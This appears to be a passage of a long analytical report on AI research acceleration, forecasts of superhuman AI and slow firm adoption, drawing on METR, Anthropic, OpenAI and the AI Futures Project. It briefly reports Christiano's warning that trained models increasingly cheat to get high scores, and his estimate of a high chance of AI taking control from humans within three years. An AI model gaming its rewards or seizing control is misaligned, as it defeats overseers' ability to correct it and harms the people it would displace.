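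The security blog ai.rud.is pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated by August. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low". In its public report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

A fuller version, which Anthropic showed to METR but did not publish, was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the report's figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true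 of Anthropic's best guess, but most readers would have taken it to mean well short of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Cotra went further, writing in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

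Anthropic also reported in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and may come near full automation by the end of that year.

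Extrapolating a share like this in a straight line is risky, because people usually hand over the easiest tasks first. The bottleneck formula also implies that if the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To reach 1.7, Claude has to speed up much of the work that people still lead, which matches what METR's interviewees described.

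### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI measures something closer to daily work: how often its agents finish a real research task without help. Its report of 18 November is the source of the success rates that earlier served to check METR's time horizons, such as the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. For premise 3, the differences between kinds of work matter more. These come from OpenAI and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report:

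| Kind of work | Tasks finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, which should surprise anyone who thinks AI has already mastered coding. This weakness matters because better code for running models gets more work out of the same chips, which is one of the main ways coding could substitute for computing power.

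AI agents are better at writing code than at coming up with research ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside OpenAI's report, some researchers on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another said that the idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had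 no confidence that this would last.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher used $600 worth a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of their team's computing power. Giving up 40% means that 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is more believable than Anthropic's figure of 12 because the staff had to consider a painful trade-off, though only a hypothetical one.

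Yet by OpenAI's own measure, progress in its models has sped up very little. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the frontier since late 2024. By contrast, METR found a 90% speedup for Anthropic.

### How both reports can be right

An agent that fails at more than half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. Suppose she gives the agent a three-hour task, spends 15 minutes explaining it and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23%, she needs 2.6 hours on average, which is 1.2 times as fast as working alone. At October's 46%, she needs 1.9 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. So OpenAI's success rates are compatible with a large effect on research, as long as checking takes little time.

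TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half instead of 15 minutes, the researcher needs 3.1 hours on average and would do better to work alone. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise could come from people choosing tasks better rather than from better agents.

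The difference between the two indices has more to do with where each comparison starts. METR compares Anthropic with its own past from March 2024, which may have been unusually slow. OpenAI compares itself with the whole frontier from late 2024, when reasoning models had already raised the pace. If one company went from 8 points a year to 16 and another went from 14 to 16, the first would have doubled its pace and the second would have barely sped up, but both would now be improving equally fast. So "twice as fast" and "17% faster" don't contradict each other. The points in this example are invented, and Anthropic's actual points are not the same as OpenAI's because each company uses its own version of the index.

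Research also takes time to reach a finished model. OpenAI's researchers ran about 11 times as much agent work in October as in May, and little of October's work can have affected the models it had already measured. The company had also paused part of its training in the summer while it strengthened security. If the agents are as useful as OpenAI's staff think, the index should rise faster in the first half of 2027. If it doesn't, the increase in agent work has produced very little improvement in the models.

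Naam is more sceptical. He argues that tests a machine can score favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even within computer science, and that the gap between forecasts and real use widens every month. This objection applies to METR's central number, which comes from an index of such tests. However, Naam acknowledges that he uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. His evidence is therefore strong against the claim that agents can already replace researchers, but much weaker against METR's claim that they speed up researchers at a different company.

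### What a self-sustaining loop would need

AI can double the pace of research without starting a runaway process. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR wrote in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* about a new economic model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself.

In a much simpler model, the answer depends on a number called *r*. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Each time the total research done so far doubles, AI improves by *r* doublings, and better AI does research proportionally faster. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the faster this happens, the lower *r* is.

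If *r* is 2 and the first doubling of AI's quality takes 12 months, the next takes 8.5 and the one after that 6, so progress speeds up without any outside help. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work. The dividing line is an *r* of 1, where every doubling takes equally long.

Bottlenecks raise the *r* needed for the loop to accelerate. Suppose chips limit research, so that AI twice as good makes it only 1.4 times as fast (2 to the power 0.5). With an *r* of 2, each doubling then takes 12 months, so progress doesn't accelerate. The loop accelerates only if *r* times the exponent is greater than 1. Real companies also buy more chips every year, which can keep progress going even if the loop alone would fade.

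METR's finding is only indirect evidence on this. It suggests that AI already contributes substantially at Anthropic. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns in the data it had, which is some reason to think *r* isn't very low, and it concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But a single doubling of the pace is consistent with every case above, including the one in which the loop dies out. If Claude leads most of Anthropic's research a year from now and Anthropic's models are still improving at only twice the old rate, then a shortage of chips, human judgement or good ideas will have kept the loop from running away.

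## Forecasts of transformative AI and why they differ

Forecasters who agree on how well AI now writes code still predict dates for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to after 2050. Much of their disagreement is about premise 4, that what happened in coding will happen in most intellectual work within a few years.

### Why coding was an easy case

Coding suits reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, because tests can grade each attempt within seconds and with little ambiguity. Models also had plenty of published code to learn from, and everything they need for the job is on a computer.

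Running a hospital ward is close to the opposite. One evening a single bed is free, and a woman of 80 with pneumonia and a man of 50 with chest pain both need it. The ward manager gives it to the woman, and the man dies two days later, though he might have died even if he had been given the bed. Two senior doctors reading the notes could disagree about the choice, and nobody can go back and try the other one. The best clue was that the man looked grey to a nurse, which may never have been recorded on a computer.

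Averaging results over many patients would help, but it would be slow. If a better way of running the ward cut deaths from 5% of patients to 4%, researchers would need roughly 6,700 patients under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A ward with 30 beds, where patients stay a week, would take more than eight years to admit both groups. Lawsuits are even harder to learn from. A case can take three years and produces one result, and a poor lawyer may win a good settlement only because the other side ran out of money.

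Developers can get feedback sooner by paying doctors or lawyers to grade the AI's work, or by having another AI grade it. But then the model learns what graders like, and a legal brief that graders like can still lose in court. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, warned in November 2026 that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He added that punishing the cheating sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

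Coding skill might carry over to other professions anyway. Some of what a model learns from code, such as splitting a job into steps and noticing when a step has failed, is useful in almost any office. AI could also reach other professions indirectly. If it gets good enough at programming and research to build better AI, its successors might learn medicine or law from far less feedback than today's models need, as young doctors do. The shortest forecasts rely mainly on this indirect route. It would still require some feedback from each profession, because anyone building a better AI to manage a hospital ward, whether human or AI, has to find out whether it manages the ward better.

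### Tests of other kinds of work

Mathematics has followed coding most closely. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof makes no illegitimate assumptions. Mathematics is therefore at least as easy to check as code, and AI's progress in it is little evidence of progress in work that is harder to check. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz describes AI as still remarkably bad at writing, which no computer can check in this way.

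OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on work that can't be checked automatically. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations set tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

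Both scores are out of date because models have improved a great deal since, but the gap between them is still informative because the tasks differ. In GDPval, the model is given all the background at once and typically has to produce a document or a spreadsheet. A freelance project can involve many files in unusual formats, and the freelancer gets paid only if the whole project is good enough for the client.

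A field can improve as fast as coding and still reach the same level years later, because models started from very different levels in the fields METR compared. If AI manages four-minute tasks in one field when it manages 16-hour tasks in coding, that field is about eight doublings behind, or two years and eight months if horizons double every four months. Most of the benchmarks METR compared also have answers a computer can score, so they contain little that resembles the ward. Premise 4 therefore has good support for work that someone can check quickly, but not much yet for other work.

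### From automated coder to superhuman AI

The most detailed forecast of the detour comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented the forecast as a story. In December 2025, the group replaced its earlier calculations with a three-stage simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025).

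The first stage ends with an *automated coder*, AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. To estimate when that will arrive, the group extended METR's trend in time horizons until it reached a threshold. Nobody knows what the threshold should be. Kokotajlo's central guess was 80% success on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the three years to one. He also shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to four.

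The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. If a model has an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, three years of work is 12.6 doublings away, which would take almost six years at the old rate. One year of work is 11 doublings away, which would take less than four years at the new rate. The full simulation also allows for slower growth in computing power, for AI that speeds up research, and for horizons that grow faster than exponentially. The group expects faster-than-exponential growth at some point because AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

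In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. A researcher with good taste may need five experiments where a colleague needs fifteen, which saves computing power as well as time. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best human's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.

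In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then continues to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI that is at least twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. It admits that its conversion of skill at AI research into general skill is very rough. That conversion is another form of premise 4, and the simulation can't test it.

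The speed of the third stage depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The group measures this with a ratio, *b*, which is the length of each doubling of AI's effect on research speed divided by the length of the previous doubling, when only taste improves. In the median case with the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, *b* was 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last and better taste alone would not produce a runaway process. In 38% of simulations, *b* was below 1. At 0.7, if the first doubling took 12 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months (12 divided by 0.3), so some other limit would have to end the process.

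Even so, Lifland gave a 60% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and a 30% chance of getting there within one. More chips would help, and he expected AI to start improving chip design and production too.

### Longer, then shorter

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the date by which each forecaster thought AI had a 50% chance of matching top experts at virtually everything. The April 2026 dates below come from subtracting a year and a half, which is how far the group said that month its medians had moved.

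| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Forecasts moved later in 2025 more because of corrections than because of events. With Lifland's median parameters, the older model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The group had overlooked diminishing returns and made a programming error. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new estimates of the time-horizon trend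 each added about a year.

Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that other people's forecasts also changed in 2025, shortening early in the year, after the first reasoning models, and then lengthening by even more in the second half.

Some newspapers exaggerated the change in the group's forecast. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, announced that the end of the world would come later than expected. The group had only ever considered 2027 the most likely single year. If 2027 has 20% of the probability and the rest is spread thinly over several decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though there is an 80% chance that it won't happen then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, had told readers to treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile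 case for speed.

The reversal in 2026 was based more on evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group cited the faster trend in time horizons and the success of Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

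In August the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method that doesn't use time horizons. It is based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Uplift is 1 if AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates only the excess over 1. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those assumptions, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

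The forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers now, and different estimates of that can move the date by three years. Kokotajlo took an uplift of 1.04, from METR's recent study of developers, as something like a lower bound, which would put the automated coder in spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, and their answers suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Together, those figures give May 2027.

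### The November update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would exist before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. The 35–65% chance of AI that can automate white-collar work before 2028 comes from the same update. The group dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

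| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 from AI today | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift as staff report it | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods all depend on information from Anthropic. They use its staff's answers, its ratings of its own work, or METR's assessment, whose best evidence Anthropic removed before publication. The forecast also came out eight days before OpenAI reported that its models were improving only slightly faster than before. Mother Jones found that OpenAI's report contained richer data than METR's and supported the views of people who take AI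 seriously but doubt a runaway process.

The earliest date, February 2027, also relies too heavily on METR's estimate. To get that date, the group kept only the simulations that matched the estimate, as if it were certain, but METR considers it very uncertain. Even in Kokotajlo's August simulations, the most aggressive in the group, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November. Suppose a report like METR's is four times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7 as it is if the figure is lower. Then odds of 1 to 24 become 4 to 24, and the chance rises from 4% to only 14%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could fairly reply that the 4% came from a model they now think is wrong. They have found several possible mistakes in it but have not reached a firm conclusion.

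In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and he worries that some people are overreacting to evidence they should have noticed months earlier.

There is also an older argument that the year is too short. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That may have been too cautious, since METR's trend, with a doubling every four months, now reaches that point at almost exactly that date. But the post also argued that even such an AI would probably not progress to fully automated research in the time left. This still counts against 2027, unless AI can take over research without reliably completing month-long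 tasks.

Since August the group's forecasts have assumed no slowdown, with AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, so a forecast of when such AI will actually exist should include some extra time for pauses and regulation.

### Why Christiano expects faster gains

Christiano reached a similar view in the same month. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, but he was speaking only for himself. In the Hinton Lectures, he argued that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two because it is starting to automate AI research, as it already has mathematics. He said this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything.

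He sees a high risk that AI will take control from humans within three years. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would call the chance roughly even. He added that no quantitative model or set of comparable events supports any such estimate, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%.

His comparison with mathematics fits some parts of AI research better than others. Researchers can score a new training method on a small model within hours, much as they can test code. Finding out whether it works on the largest models can take weeks and many chips, and people can argue for a long time about whether the finished model is honest or gives good medical advice. The fast forecasts assume that the parts of AI research that can be checked quickly and clearly matter most.

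The alarm of November 2026 also reflects fewer independent opinions than the number of people who voiced it. Mother Jones describes the people who warn of AI takeover as a small world, and mentions that Christiano and METR's Cotra are married. Kokotajlo has said that he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher on how fast uplift doubles. Several of these forecasters changed their dates in response to the same report. Even in this community, according to Mother Jones, most people still think the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

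### Panels, surveys and prediction sites

Larger groups expect AGI later and often define it more strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) expected it in 2047.

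Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. The experts therefore gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, and their median without that assumption would be later. The word "every" can also make the dates later, since someone who expects AI to overtake professionals in all but a handful of occupations by 2030 could still answer 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

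Definitions matter just as much on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. In July 2026, its users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. To count as general, a system must, among other things, be able to assemble a model car from instructions, which requires physical as well as intellectual skills.

AI researchers gave inconsistent answers in a large 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The AI Futures Project notes that their median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines able to do every human occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether researchers were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year. AI Impacts asked again in December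 2024 and got 2042. These answers suggest that many AI researchers, however good at their own work, haven't thought much about forecasting.

None of these people had seen METR's November report, and those who answered AI Impacts did so before coding agents were in wide use. The report might not have changed their forecasts much, though. In an August 2025 pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Even when asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave only a 20.5% chance and the median superforecaster 18%. Many already expected AI to master a set of day-long research tasks by 2027, so they would have learned little from its success. They were more doubtful that good AI researchers would speed up progress that much than that AI would become good at research.

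### What the sceptics think will stop it

In the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works, as a child does by pushing cups off tables. The best reply is that AI has since proved theorems and written large programs without learning that way. Those tasks don't require physical experience, so these successes weaken his objection for work at a computer, including AI research, but not for jobs like nursing or plumbing.

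Marcus objects instead that present systems are too unreliable to trust, and Antena 3 quotes him dismissing *AI 2027* as a work of fiction. METR's time horizons at 80% reliability have grown along with those at 50%, which is evidence against his view. But on OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task that agents finish reliably seems to have hardly grown in 2026, which supports it. Unreliability also matters much less in coding, where tests catch many mistakes, than on a hospital ward.

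Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away because AI agents still lack several abilities. One is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience. A new secretary learns in her first month which clients pay late, but a model starts each job with the same trained parameters and only the notes someone gives it. Kokotajlo is otherwise dismissive of claims about AI's limits, but in December 2025 he named the lack of continual learning as one of two limits that seemed especially plausible. The other was that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn.

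He answered first that AI may not need these abilities to automate AI research, because it could keep huge files of notes, learn from the work of thousands of copies and have its parameters updated often. He also argued that once research is moving much faster, AI could help find whatever is missing. The second answer depends on the first, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a researcher needs the missing abilities.

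Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the cost of training AI, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power for each gain, and the computing power used for it can't grow faster than the total for long. If this training takes 1% of a company's computing power and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, its share would be 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. After four it would be 123%, which is impossible, so its growth has to fall from tenfold to threefold a year.

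In December 2025, Kokotajlo found this argument convincing enough to think a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. A year later the slowdown hasn't come, though his two years aren't up. AI could delay the limit by finding cheaper training methods. Ord's mechanism is the easiest of the four to check, because companies' spending on chips is fairly public and the capabilities index will show whether progress slows as that spending levels off.

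Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that people were starting to realize how uneven AI's abilities are and how much inertia the real world has. Inertia is a reason to expect society to change late, but it doesn't necessarily delay the AI itself.

Revenue gives another clue to whose assumptions are right. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that fourfold growth or more in 2026 would shorten his forecast and that a doubling or less would lengthen it. In a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on LessWrong, one suggested sign of an approaching automated coder was revenue from AI coding set to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. More direct tests exist for most of the assumptions behind these dates:

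| Assumption | Date implied | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times, and the recent pace holds (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | The models of Anthropic and OpenAI improve no faster in the first half of 2027 than before |
| Uplift was 2 in August 2026, and the excess doubles every five months (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder in May 2028 | A sound trial finds that programmers gain much more or much less |
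| Reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep expanding quickly (Ord) | Slower progress from 2027 | The capabilities index keeps rising at the 2026 rate after spending on chips levels off |
| AI needs new ideas before it can learn on the job (Karpathy) | AGI in about a decade | An AI is clearly better at a new job in its fourth week than in its first, without retraining by its developer |
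| AGI must beat nine in ten professionals in every non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if before 2100 | AI handles disputed, slow work such as lawsuits for a year with results as good as people's |

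## How fast firms and workers adapt

If Lifland and his colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027, an insurance company will still have the same staff, software and contracts the day after it appears. Premise 5 of the argument is that firms, workers, defenders and governments take years or decades to adjust. History supports this well for firms, and some people find it reassuring because slow change would give workers time to prepare.

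### Why electric motors took forty years

New York and London had generating stations by 1881 (History News Network). Yet in 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

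Factories gained most from giving each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and the old one was still profitable. Electricity did not supply half of American factory power until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade, and David attributed about half of the surge to electric motors.

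An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot without changing how it handles claims may settle them only slightly faster. If a claim waits two days at each of four desks and needs 20 minutes of work at each, a chatbot that halves the work still leaves the customer waiting eight days. To do much better, the insurer has to let an AI agent settle simple claims from start to finish, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and train the clerks to handle disputed claims.

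The redesign can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who settle 100 claims an hour, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the process for a year. The other 90 settle 90 claims an hour. Statisticians record the same wage bill and 10% less output, because they don't count the better process as output. The next year, all 100 clerks are back and settle 120 claims an hour. Measured productivity rises by a third in that year (120 divided by 90), although the true improvement is 20% and took two years.

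This theory is convenient for anyone selling AI, because they can use it to explain disappointing results as a sign of investment. But if the theory is right, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms within a few years. If they don't, they probably wasted the money.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, built a general argument on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean "minor". They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. Narayanan, in slides based on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

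| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

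Here "adaptation" means changing organisations and laws to get more out of AI. It doesn't cover what a hospital that uses no AI has to do to keep attackers out.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An air traffic control system stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology would still be stuck with it if AI became twice as clever. Because their case never depended on AI progress stalling, they found it strange that many readers became more receptive to their essay after GPT-5 disappointed them. They do admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

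Part of Narayanan's argument concerns capabilities. He thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, infers that each round of progress would have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one. This looks wrong for software, where laboratories can learn from automatic tests and from their own use of AI. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed at a time when most American firms didn't use AI at all. Narayanan's point is much stronger for hospital wards and lawsuits, where feedback comes only from real cases.

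### Few firms, heavy users

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of firms whether they use AI. In November 2025 it changed the question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a chart that joins the old and new figures is misleading. Under the new question, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

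Other figures are higher, mostly because they measure something different. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey that asks individuals about their own work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* asks companies how far they have got in adopting AI and whether it has affected their operating profit.

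| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI, around the end of 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | about 41% |
| Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up agents, 2026 | 40% (27% a year earlier) |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit, 2026 | 37% (no change) |

The last two rows fit the J-curve, since many companies are spending on agents before they see a profit, but they fit equally well with the view that agents aren't very useful to most companies yet. McKinsey's next survey or two should help distinguish between these explanations.

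If adoption follows the usual S-curve, the odds that a firm uses AI grow by a constant factor in each period. Going from 18% to 22% raises the odds by 28%. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI around the end of 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT. That is far faster than factories adopted electricity, although reporting AI use in a survey is a much lower bar than running half the machines on electricity. Adoption would still be slow compared with the growth in AI capabilities. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the length of task AI can complete will have grown about a thousandfold by the end of 2029.

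Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, says that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In 2023, firms expected use to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. A sudden rush to adopt AI would therefore probably show up in firms' plans some months in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize popular adoption figures because having access to AI is different from using it much. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they point out that it then took about a year to reach 200 million. (Growth later sped up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.) Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. According to an estimate in Narayanan's slides, when about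 40% of American adults used generative AI, people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that using AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive.

The AI laboratories' revenue has grown faster than the adoption surveys would suggest. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026, and Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's had topped $65 billion by the end of July. The surveys and the revenue figures can both be right, because a yes-or-no survey doesn't measure how much AI each firm uses. Suppose 20 firms out of 100 each spend $1,000 on AI. A year later, two more firms have started running agents all day, at $50,000 each. Adoption has risen from 20% to 22%, but spending has grown sixfold. So AI is spreading slowly across firms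 while a minority of them use far more of it, and a worker's prospects depend a great deal on which kind of firm employs her.

### Which harms wait for employers

Slow adoption by employers delays the harm their adoption causes, such as job losses. It doesn't delay harm that needs only a few users, such as a cyberattack, as the hospital example showed. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that risks arise when someone deploys AI, but a single gang deploying it can be enough for an attack.

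Members of the public can also cause or suffer harm through AI before employers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AI companions and "AI psychosis", which took most observers by surprise. Jobs can disappear before the employer adopts AI, too. Chegg, which sold homework help, laid off staff after students turned to chatbots.

People who take comfort in slow adoption are also assuming that it will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies.

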